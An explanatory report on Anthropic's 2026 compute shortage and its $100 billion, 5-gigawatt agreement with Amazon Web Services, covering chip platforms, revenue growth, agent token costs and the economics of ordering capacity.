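# Anthropic's compute shortage and its April 2026 agreement with Amazon Web Services

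## The companies, the chips and the units of computing capacity

On 20 April 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, committed to spending more than $100 billion over ten years with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In return it secured up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, and it expected nearly 1 gigawatt to be running by the end of the year. Amazon invested a further $5 billion in Anthropic on the same day. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that growth at its recent pace "places an inevitable strain on our infrastructure" and that reliability and performance had suffered for free users and subscribers, especially at peak hours.

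The most obvious explanation for the agreement is that Anthropic was short of computers and bought more. To test this, readers need to know what Anthropic was short of, how the industry measures it, and what arrangements Amazon and Anthropic already had.

### Training, inference and tokens

AI companies use the word "compute" for the specialised chips they use to build and run their models, along with the data centres and power those chips need. Training is the process of building a model, and it can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months for the most advanced models. Inference is running the finished model each time somebody asks it something. Claude reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of one, and every token requires some computation.

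Demand for inference can therefore grow both because more people use AI and because each person uses it more. Lennart Heim, a researcher who formerly led work on compute at the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology, said in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that if ten times more people use AI ten times more heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times more compute. Inference demand also peaks when people are awake and working, while training runs continuously.

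Heim prefers to divide the total into research and serving, since researchers need chips for testing ideas as well as for large training runs. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of it went on serving customers. Whether customers notice a shortage therefore depends partly on how Anthropic divides its chips and partly on how many it has.

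### Why companies quote gigawatts

A gigawatt is a billion watts of electrical power, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. It became shorthand for the size of AI data centres partly because power is one of the limits on how fast anyone can build them. Heim describes gas turbine makers who, after a decade of flat sales, face requests for several times their usual output. Gigawatts also provide a common unit for chips of different makes, which a count of chips does not.

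A figure in gigawatts doesn't show how much computing is done, partly because newer chips get more work from the same electricity. When Amazon (2024) announced Trainium3, the third generation of its AI chip, it promised better power efficiency and expected the large servers built from it to perform four times as well as those built from Trainium2. The April agreement covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and a fourth generation, so the amount of computing from 5 gigawatts could vary considerably with the mix. Some of a site's electricity also goes to cooling, and neither company specified whether the 5 gigawatts covers the chips alone or everything on the site. Software also affects how much computing gets done, because badly adapted code leaves chips waiting for data.

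The figure of "up to" 5 gigawatts also has no date attached. Amazon listed it in its results for the first quarter of 2026, next to about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity for OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. OpenAI's capacity only begins to arrive in 2027. In October 2025, Amazon reported that it had added 3.8 gigawatts of power capacity in twelve months, more than any other cloud provider. At that rate, Amazon would need about sixteen months to add 5 gigawatts for Anthropic, even if it gave Anthropic every new site.

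### Trainium, TPUs and GPUs

Claude runs mainly on chips from three designers. Nvidia sells graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw images but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Google designs the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon designs Trainium, which handles both training and inference. Amazon promotes Trainium on cost. When it launched its Trainium2 servers in December 2024, it advertised 30 to 40 per cent better performance for the price than the GPU servers it was then renting out. This is Amazon's own comparison of products it sells, and how well it holds for a given model depends a good deal on the software.

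A model trained on one of these chips needs engineering work before it can run on another. A model is a long series of operations on large tables of numbers, and each type of chip stores and moves those numbers differently, so the operations have to be translated into instructions for the particular chip. A program called a compiler does much of this automatically. For the operations that take the most time, engineers often write the instructions by hand, in small programs called kernels. They then have to split the model across many chips, arrange how data moves between them, and check that the answers match those from other hardware.

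Amazon supplies a software kit, Neuron, for running code on its Trainium chips, and advertises that developers can bring their existing code with few changes. But SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reports that Anthropic uses a custom inference engine and kernels written specifically for Trainium.

For almost two weeks in 2025, a hidden bug in the compiler for Google's TPUs affected answers from Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, according to InfoQ's (2025) account of Anthropic's investigation. The bug was in the step that picks out the most likely next tokens. Anthropic said at the time that each of its hardware platforms "requires specific optimizations" and that it holds all of them to strict standards of equivalence. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in a blog post about the investigation that he had not appreciated how much complexity the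 mix of platforms added.

So spare chips of one kind cannot immediately relieve a shortage of another. Anthropic had nevertheless done most of the work needed to use different kinds of chips before 2026. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, the company built a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and told investors that this took years of heavy investment. The size of the April commitment is more notable because Anthropic could take capacity from several suppliers and its software did not tie it to Amazon.

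### Amazon and Anthropic before 2026

Anthropic's Claude joined Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service through which businesses use AI models from several developers, in April 2023. That September, Amazon announced a $4 billion investment in Anthropic, and Anthropic named AWS its primary cloud provider. In November 2024, Amazon announced that Anthropic had also made AWS its primary training partner and would build future models on Amazon's chips. Until then, Claude had run on Nvidia hardware. Amazon invested another $4 billion but remained a minority investor without a seat on the board, as *AI Power Couple Recommits* noted at the time.

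"Primary" has never meant exclusive. Google was also an investor and supplier, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced a further purchase of Google's TPUs.

The $8 billion reached Anthropic more gradually than the two announcements suggest. According to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, it invested $5.3 billion between the third quarter of 2023 and the end of 2024, $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025 and $1.4 billion in the fourth. Amazon invested through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. By the end of 2025 some had converted, and Amazon valued its whole holding at about $60.6 billion, with $14.8 billion in non-voting shares and an estimated $45.8 billion in notes. Amazon therefore stood to gain a great deal from Anthropic's growth before the two companies signed anything in 2026, apart from what Anthropic paid it for computing.

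Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design arm, on future generations of Trainium. Amazon says the two teams are in touch almost daily about anything from low-level code to the architecture of the next chip. This gives Amazon a demanding customer to test its designs against and gives Anthropic some say over hardware it will later rent.

### Project Rainier

The largest product of the relationship before 2026 was Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips that Amazon built for Anthropic. A cluster is a set of chips wired together closely enough to work on one task. Amazon announced the project in December 2024, promising hundreds of thousands of chips and more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its then-current models.

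The hard part of training a single model on thousands of chips is connecting them. Each chip does a share of the work and has to keep exchanging results with the others, so a slow connection leaves the whole group idle. Amazon's account of the project describes two levels of connection. Fast direct links join four servers of 16 chips each into a 64-chip unit, which Amazon calls an UltraServer. A second network connects the UltraServers, both within and between data centres. Half a million chips make up about 7,800 UltraServers.

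Rainier was in use by 29 October 2025, with nearly 500,000 chips, less than a year after the announcement. Its best-known site is an $11 billion campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which had seven buildings when it opened, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The campus is planned to have 30 buildings and draw up to 2.2 gigawatts, enough for more than 1.5 million homes, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus*. Amazon describes the cluster as spread across several US data centres, including the Indiana campus, although press reports placed all of the chips in Indiana.

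In October 2025 Amazon expected Claude to be running on more than one million Trainium2 chips by the end of the year. Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) took this as the size Rainier itself would reach. But in April 2026 Anthropic said it was using over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, while Amazon, announcing the same agreement, still described Rainier as having nearly half a million. The simplest explanation is that Rainier holds roughly half of the Trainium2 chips that Claude uses and the rest are elsewhere in AWS. On either count, Anthropic was already using one of the largest collections of AI chips in the world when it complained of strain.

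### Revenue, capacity and commitments

In its April 2026 announcement, Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at more than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. A run rate projects a full year's revenue from sales over a shorter period (Fortune, 2026). For example, a company that sells $2.5 billion of services in one month has a run rate of $30 billion, regardless of its sales in the other eleven months. Standard accounting rules do not define the measure, and companies calculate it in different ways.

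Recognised revenue is what a company has earned, under accounting rules, from services already delivered. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic's was $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, ahead of selling shares to the public. Forlini gives $11.6 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first, the three months before Anthropic announced a run rate above $30 billion. The first-quarter revenue and the run rate do not conflict. The run rate better reflects customer demand on the chips in April, while recognised revenue is a better guide to what Anthropic could afford.

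In purchase agreements, "up to" means a maximum. Anthropic has secured at most 5 gigawatts under its agreement with Amazon, and a smaller amount would still be consistent with the announcement. The phrase can also apply to money, as in Anthropic's agreement to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX under contracts that either side can cancel from early 2027.

A minimum commitment, by contrast, sets a floor on spending. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110.0 billion through April 2036 "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus, quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If Anthropic spends less, it must, with some exceptions, pay the difference, which the industry calls a true-up payment. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) stresses that Anthropic pays only as Amazon delivers the capacity. Amazon mostly records AWS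 revenue when customers use the service, so a ten-year commitment adds almost nothing to its reported sales on the day of signing.

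## How use of Claude grew in early 2026

Anthropic's run-rate revenue more than tripled in a little over three months. The company put it at about $9 billion for the end of 2025, $14 billion on 12 February 2026 and more than $30 billion on 6 April, according to statements collected in a Hacker News thread started by meetpateltech, *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation*. The Amazon announcement of 20 April repeated the $30 billion figure from two weeks earlier. Anthropic's next figure was $47 billion, reached at some point in May. If the run rate grew steadily between 6 April and then, it was roughly $34 billion to $37 billion on the day of the Amazon agreement.

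This growth was fast even for Anthropic, which said in February that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. At exactly tenfold a year, going from $9 billion to $30 billion would take a little over six months, but Anthropic did it in about three.

### Run rate and recognised revenue

Anthropic calculates its run rate by adding two figures, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters Breakingviews column that Willison (2026) quotes. The first is the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use, multiplied by 13 to cover 364 days. The second is monthly subscription income multiplied by 12. If pay-by-use sales made up four-fifths of a $30 billion run rate, they would total about $1.85 billion over four weeks, and subscriptions would bring in $500 million a month.

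Anthropic recognised $4.731 billion in revenue in the first quarter, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. That total includes January and February, when sales were much smaller. A constant run rate of $9 billion would have produced $2.25 billion in a quarter, and a constant $30 billion would have produced $7.5 billion. Growth from $9 billion to $30 billion over the quarter would have produced about $4.4 billion if it compounded smoothly, or about $4.9 billion if it followed a straight line. Actual revenue falls between these two estimates, so the $30 billion run rate Anthropic announced in early April looks like a fair measure of its sales at the time.

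The quarterly figures also show when growth sped up. Fortune (2026), drawing on documents that Bloomberg saw, gives $787 million for the second quarter of 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives $1.382 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and $11.555 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting these figures from the totals for longer periods gives the remaining quarters of 2025.

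| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| April to June 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
| July to September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| October to December 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |

Growth slowed through 2025, then jumped in early 2026. Projecting the fourth quarter's growth forward would have given about $3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, a little under two-thirds of what Anthropic earned. The figures don't show what Anthropic itself was planning for.

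Revenue is also an imperfect measure of how heavily the chips were used. Free users add load without revenue, and an expensive model brings in more per token than a cheap one. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Between those quarters, revenue rose more than fivefold while spending on compute slightly less than doubled. Some of the difference could come from chips serving more tokens than before, higher revenue per token, or Anthropic moving chips from research to customers, but the totals don't show how much each contributed.

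### Businesses and developers

Customers who pay for what they use provided about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or roughly 80 per cent, Kahn reports from the prospectus. They are mainly businesses and developers whose own software sends requests to Claude and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). Some buy directly from Anthropic and others through a cloud service such as Amazon's Bedrock, where Anthropic counted more than 100,000 customers in April.

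The number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year grew more than twelvefold in a year, from 950 at the end of September 2025 to 11,900 at the end of September 2026, according to Tully. He calls them enterprises, but according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026), the count also includes "prosumers", individuals who use Claude heavily for their own work.

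Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that over 1,000 customers were spending more than $1 million a year in April, the month of the Amazon agreement. Franzen's *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026) gives more than 1,900 for the end of September. The April count is based on annual spending projected from a shorter period, while the September count includes only customers who had actually spent $1 million over twelve months, so the real increase was probably larger than the difference between the two counts.

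Much of the growth came from customers who were already using Claude. Companies measure this with net revenue retention, which usually compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier. Anthropic's was about 900 per cent at the end of September, so on that definition its existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier.

This kind of growth is hard to forecast. Kahn notes that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without long-term commitments, and that contracts let customers cut their use with little or no notice. Customers can also increase their use without signing anything new, up to the rate limit Anthropic has set for their account. A few buyers can also make a large difference, since Sacra reports that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

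### The consumer surge of February and March

Claude's phone app ranked No. 131 on Apple's US App Store at the end of January, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026). It spent much of February in the top 20, then rose from sixth to first in the last few days of the month.

That final climb coincided with a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had refused to drop safeguards against using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it lost its Pentagon contract on Friday 27 February. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day. By Saturday, Claude led US app downloads, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), and some social media users were urging others to drop ChatGPT.

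Sensor Tower ranked Claude first across all US phone systems on Monday 2 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Fortune (2026) put it fifth on Google's Play store that day, with ChatGPT second. Sensor Tower may have combined downloads from Apple's and Google's stores, so a big enough lead on iPhones would explain the difference. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 March that, according to Anthropic, more than a million people had signed up on each day of that week, and that Claude was the top AI app in Apple's store in more than 20 countries.

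App rankings mostly reflect new downloads, so they can exaggerate a change in use. By 2 March, Claude's daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year, but its free active users had risen by just over 60 per cent. Claude still had far fewer users than its main rival, ChatGPT, which had about 250.5 million daily users on phones on 2 March, according to ChatAI's *Claude App Downloads Jump as Anthropic’s Pentagon Clash Draws Attention*. Anthropic had not disclosed Claude's total number of consumer users, and estimates ranged from 18 million to 30 million, according to Powered by AI's *Anthropic’s Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing*.

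Consumer-spending research firm Indagari analysed card transactions from about 28 million US consumers and found that paid Claude subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* reports that the steepest rise ran from late January through February, that lapsed users came back in record numbers in February, and that most new subscribers chose the $20 plan. The card data leaves out free users and business accounts, but an Anthropic spokesperson separately confirmed that paid subscriptions had more than doubled.

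The rise in subscriptions therefore began weeks before the Pentagon ended the contract. The standoff was already in the news for part of that time, but Anthropic was also releasing new products, and in February it ran Super Bowl ads promising to keep Claude ad-free. The dispute probably caused most of the spike at the end of February and the start of March, but a smaller share of the doubling in subscriptions.

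Anthropic worked to keep its new users. On 2 March it gave free users a memory feature previously limited to subscribers and made it easier to import chat histories from other chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). Seven weeks later, in the Amazon announcement, Anthropic said that "unprecedented consumer growth" in particular had strained its service.

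Anthropic earns four-fifths of its revenue from metered customers, but its subscribers can put far more load on the system than their monthly fees suggest, because subscriptions include agents as well as chat.

### Claude Code and Cowork

Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025. A developer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug, and it reads the code, edits files, runs tests and returns the changes for review. Cowork works the same way on documents, spreadsheets and other office work.

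Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the investment firm Inter Capital. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) also gives the $2.5 billion figure, and gives Claude Code's share of enterprise coding as 54 per cent. Inter Capital cites surveys in which Claude as a whole has 42 to 54 per cent, so the market share is less certain than the revenue.

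The $2.5 billion was about 18 per cent of Anthropic's run rate in mid-February. That share understates how much of Claude's use involved agents, because other companies also build coding tools and agents on Claude through the API. Their payments would not normally count as Claude Code revenue. Cowork's revenue is harder to separate out, because the prospectus divides revenue into metered sales and subscriptions, and Cowork users can fall under either.

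Adoption grew partly because employers stopped reserving these tools for programmers. The AI Economy's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem* (2026) describes companies giving Claude Code to their whole workforce. An engineer at one of them, Intercom, wrote that the rollout had removed the divide between people who could build software and people who could not. Such accounts come from enthusiasts, and access doesn't guarantee use. Still, they fit with The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, which reports that demand for Claude Code and Cowork "took the company by surprise this year".

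### Why an agent uses more compute than a chat

A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so in a chat, the app sends it the conversation so far with each new question. The model writes an answer, then does no more work for that user until they have read it and typed something else.

An agent works in a loop:

1. The software sends the model the task, some standing instructions and a description of the tools it can use.
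2. The model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a test.
3. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text.
4. The software sends the whole text back to the model, which chooses the next action.

Each pass through the loop is a separate call to the model. The text the model reads at each call is its context, which gets longer every time.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a chat question arrives with 2,000 tokens of context and gets a 500-token answer, for a total of 2,500. An agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code and needs 40 calls to fix a bug. At each call the model writes 500 tokens and the tools return 1,500, so the context grows by 2,000 tokens a time. The number of tokens the model reads over the whole job is

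40 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 39) = 2,360,000.

The model also writes 20,000 tokens, which brings the total to 2.38 million, or about 950 times as many as the chat. About two-thirds of the reading is text that the agent collected during the job and reread at every later call. This part grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so in a job of 80 calls the agent would read 7.92 million tokens, more than three times as many.

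Providers avoid much of this work through prompt caching, which stores the intermediate results when the model first reads a passage so that later calls can load them instead of repeating the computation. With perfect caching, the 40-call job would process only 98,000 tokens of context from scratch. The 20,000 tokens it writes would bring the total to 118,000, about 47 times the chat. In practice, the load would fall between the two ratios because caches expire, the stored results take up memory that other users' requests need, and the model still has to read those results for every new token it writes.

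Writing also takes more work per token than reading, because a model can process a long passage all at once but produces an answer one token at a time. This is one reason output costs more. Sacra lists Sonnet 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models in late 2026, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

People can also run several agents at once, and an agent can start others, each with its own context. Sacra reports that in September 2026, about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological datasets. That is about 221,000 tokens per agent, and the total equals the tokens used by 84,000 of the chats in the earlier example.

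A person who moves from chatting to running agents can add as much load as dozens, possibly hundreds, of new chat users. Morningstar describes this shift across Anthropic's customers, with more agents completing more steps and using more tokens on each task. Most of the added load would not show up in counts of users and sign-ups.

### Flat fees, metered use and the working day

Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and the Max plans, which have larger usage allowances, cost $100 or $200. Unlike API customers, who pay for every token, subscribers pay nothing extra for another task until they reach their limit, so they have no financial reason to keep a job short or pick a smaller model.

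At the list prices for Sonnet 5.5, the chat in the example costs an API customer just under one cent. The agent's job costs $4.92 without caching, or about 85 cents if re-reading cached text costs a tenth of the normal rate. At 85 cents each, $20 buys about 24 such jobs, roughly one per working day. A Pro subscriber who pays $20 a month and runs five a day, if the limits allowed it, would use more than $90 worth in a month. Anthropic may not lose money on this subscriber, because its costs differ from its list prices, but the extra usage brings in no extra revenue.

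Customers who pay by usage have a reason to use less, and some organisations have already cut back because of the cost, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. When these customers use more, they also pay more, which helps to pay for the chips. A flat fee gives subscribers no such reason to use less, so a provider short of capacity has to set limits on them. The growth in early 2026 made the need for limits more pressing, since most new subscribers were on the cheapest paid plan and many other new users paid nothing.

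API customers and subscribers also differ in when they use Claude. Anthropic gives API customers a discount on batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer and can wait for a quieter time. A subscription costs the same at any hour, so subscribers save no money by avoiding the busy hours.

In March 2026 Anthropic's peak hours were 5 a.m. to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, or 30 hours a week, according to The AI Economy. That is 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York and the afternoon in most of western Europe, so the peak falls when the European and American working days overlap.

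Anthropic cannot store unused computing time, so it needs enough chips for the busiest hours, though it can use some of them for research or batch jobs when demand falls. In March it temporarily doubled subscribers' allowances outside the peak window, which suggests that it had chips to spare then. For subscribers, at least, the shortage that month was worst during the 30 peak hours.

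## Why Anthropic's capacity did not keep pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a data centre takes "a year or two" to build or reserve (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). On that estimate, Anthropic had to order most of its April 2026 capacity between April 2024 and April 2025. Its revenue run rate at the end of 2024 was about $1 billion, a thirtieth of the figure it announced in April 2026.

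### From an order to working chips

Chips, a building, electricity and software all have to be ready before a customer can use new capacity, so the start date depends on whichever is ready last.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In January 2026 it announced plans to spend up to $56 billion on expansion that year, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American. Lennart Heim told the magazine that TSMC cannot risk building a factory without customers, because one running below 80 per cent of capacity could bankrupt it. Memory chips are also short. Heim said their makers want to expand but lack suitable factory space, and the few companies that can build it are fully booked.

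Amodei's figure of a year or two is for the data centre. Project Rainier went into use less than a year after it was announced, but Amazon may have begun work on it before the announcement.

Equipment also arrives in batches. The research group Epoch AI, which Heim co-founded, describes a later order of Google's TPUs for Anthropic in which lenders expect to release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. The first racks can be working long before the last ones arrive, but a customer's capacity in the first few months can be well below the announced total.

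Adapting software to different chips probably added little delay in early 2026, since Anthropic already ran Claude on Trainium, TPUs and GPUs. Each new generation of chip still requires some adaptation.

Anthropic can get capacity much sooner by renting a data centre that another company has already built. In May 2026 it rented the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits the same week, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*. But Forlini reports that Anthropic has also signed up for $125 billion to $150 billion of capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

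### Ordering before demand is known

A company that orders too little compute loses sales and serves its customers poorly, while one that orders too much pays for extra chips that bring in no revenue. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on compute to serve customers and has to order next year's supply now. It sees a 25 per cent chance of needing $3 billion of compute, a 30 per cent chance of $5 billion, a 25 per cent chance of $10 billion and a 20 per cent chance of $30 billion.

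Each $1 billion of compute brings in $3 billion of sales, the ratio in a simplified model that Amodei gave Patel. Every $1 billion of shortage then costs $2 billion in lost profit, and every $1 billion of idle compute costs $1 billion. If the company orders $10 billion, its expected cost from both kinds of error, in billions of dollars, is

0.25 × 7 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.20 × 20 × 2 = 11.25.

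The table gives the same calculation for other orders and other costs, in billions of dollars.

| Order | Shortage costs 2, idle compute costs 1 | Shortage costs 2, idle compute costs 4 | Shortage costs 6, idle compute costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| 5 | 13.0 | **14.5** | 38.0 |
| 10 | **11.3** | 21.0 | 27.3 |
| 30 | 19.3 | 77.0 | **19.3** |

The forecast is the same in every column, but the best order ranges from $5 billion to $30 billion. If being $1 short costs *s* and having $1 idle costs *i*, the company should place the smallest order that has at least an *s*/(*s* + *i*) chance of covering demand. With the costs in the first column, the required chance is two-thirds. The best order is therefore $10 billion, which covers demand 80 per cent of the time, while $5 billion covers it only 55 per cent of the time.

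A company that follows this rule and orders $10 billion still has a one-in-five chance of ending up $20 billion short, so a shortage is weak evidence that the order was a mistake.

Amodei's own argument is closest to the middle column, where idle compute is very expensive. He told Patel that Anthropic's run rate was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Buying enough compute for that level of revenue would cost $1 trillion a year for five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

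Customers can also leave, which adds to that risk. According to Kahn, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of sales under contract but not yet delivered in June 2026, less than its revenue for the second quarter alone. The company has been offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend, which would make demand easier to predict.

A larger order is more attractive because researchers can use chips that customers don't need, and because a shortage can cost more than that month's lost sales. A customer who leaves over poor service may take years of future spending elsewhere.

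### What Anthropic had planned for

In the February interview, which Fortune (2026) reported on the 14th, Amodei was much surer about the technology than about sales. He had a hunch that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses" would exist within a year or two. But he thought it might take another year or two, perhaps even five, for trillions of dollars in revenue to follow. Misjudging the timing by a couple of years could ruin a company that had already ordered the data centres.

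He said Anthropic had bought enough compute for strong growth but not enough to "capture the full 10x a year". He also guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some of its competitors, he said, and some of them did not seem to understand the risks they were taking. He argued that Anthropic could plan more safely because businesses are steadier customers than consumers. About two weeks later, Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States.

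In early April, Amodei was still signalling that he would rather lose customers temporarily than buy too much compute and damage Anthropic's margins, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Anthropic announced the AWS agreement 18 days after that report.

At Anthropic's developer conference on 6 May, Amodei said that the company had tried to plan for tenfold annual growth and saw 80-fold, "and so that is the reason we have had difficulties with compute", according to VentureBeat. Fortune (2026) also reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth. But in a longer quotation in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*, he describes a range from growing "a little" to growing tenfold. Tenfold was therefore the most growth Anthropic considered, and he did not say how much growth its compute orders assumed.

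The 80-fold figure is the first quarter's growth projected over a full year. Growing 80-fold in a year means roughly tripling every three months, while growing tenfold means multiplying by about 1.8. From a run rate of $9 billion at the end of December, the tenfold pace leads to $16 billion at the end of March, and the 80-fold pace leads to $27 billion. By then, demand was about 1.7 times the top of Anthropic's range, a much smaller gap than the eightfold difference between the annual figures.

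That could still cause serious trouble at peak hours, because Anthropic could not quickly add 70 per cent more capacity. If it ordered for the middle of its range, the gap was larger.

### Research and customers on the same chips

The shortage also depended on how much of its compute Anthropic used to serve customers. Amodei told Patel that an AI company first decides how much compute to buy, and demand then determines how much is left for research. In his simplified model, a company spends $100 billion on compute and uses half of it to serve customers. That half brings in $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. If demand is higher than the company expected, research gets less compute and profit rises, while lower demand leaves more for research and the company may lose money.

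Anthropic's accounts fit only part of this model. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, a split of about 60 to 40. Kahn puts the cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, up 135 per cent from a year earlier. Total spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.334 billion to $8.945 billion over the same period, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

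| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | about $1.02 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Serving as a share of the total | 44% | 27% |

Only about a fifth of the extra spending went to serving customers, in a half-year when many of them were hitting limits. Most of the rest went to research and training. These shares are approximate because the cost of serving may exclude free users and include some expenses other than compute. The half-year totals also don't show what happened in the worst weeks of March and April. Still, they give no sign that demand took compute away from research overall, although researchers may have had less than Anthropic intended.

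Moving a fifth of the remaining $6.5 billion to serving customers would have increased Anthropic's spending on serving them by more than half. But Anthropic could not have moved chips so freely, because interrupting a large training run delays the next model. Amodei protects research because he thinks a company that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers anyway.

Anthropic scheduled training around peak hours to reduce costs, a source told Axios. This frees chips when customers most need them, but only where research and customers share the same pool of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers may not control the capacity that serves their models through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google, so they may be unable to switch it to research.

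### An industry short of chips and power

Other companies were short of compute too. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as its coding assistant, Codex, reached four million developers a week. Heim expects the whole industry to remain somewhat constrained, because software companies are used to growing a hundredfold at short notice and the makers of chips and turbines can't expand that quickly.

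Amodei estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and that the amount was roughly tripling each year. By that estimate, the 5 gigawatts in the AWS agreement equals a third to a half of what the industry was adding that year. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported somewhat slower growth in *Data Insights*, finding that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold, so the hardware was improving at running agents faster than raw computing power suggests. Both rates are far below tenfold, and most AI companies could not have grown tenfold at the same time without much more efficient models.

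A company's compute can grow faster than the total supply if the company takes a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. That left plenty of AI compute outside the leading developers, though much of it was presumably already in use or under contract.

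To get more compute, Anthropic had to compete with much richer companies, including its own suppliers. The company warns in its prospectus, quoted by Forlini, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's.

Industry-wide scarcity helps explain why Anthropic could not fix its shortage quickly, but not why it had less compute than OpenAI to begin with. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios. Heim's explanation is that OpenAI has had more money and a higher valuation, and "they simply have more compute".

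### Whether Anthropic bought too cautiously

Amodei's February comments are the best evidence that Anthropic accepted some risk of a compute shortage even if growth continued at its usual pace. Its run rate had grown roughly tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, yet he said its orders would not cover another year like that. He was mainly discussing capacity for 2027, so the comments don't show how much Anthropic had ordered for early 2026.

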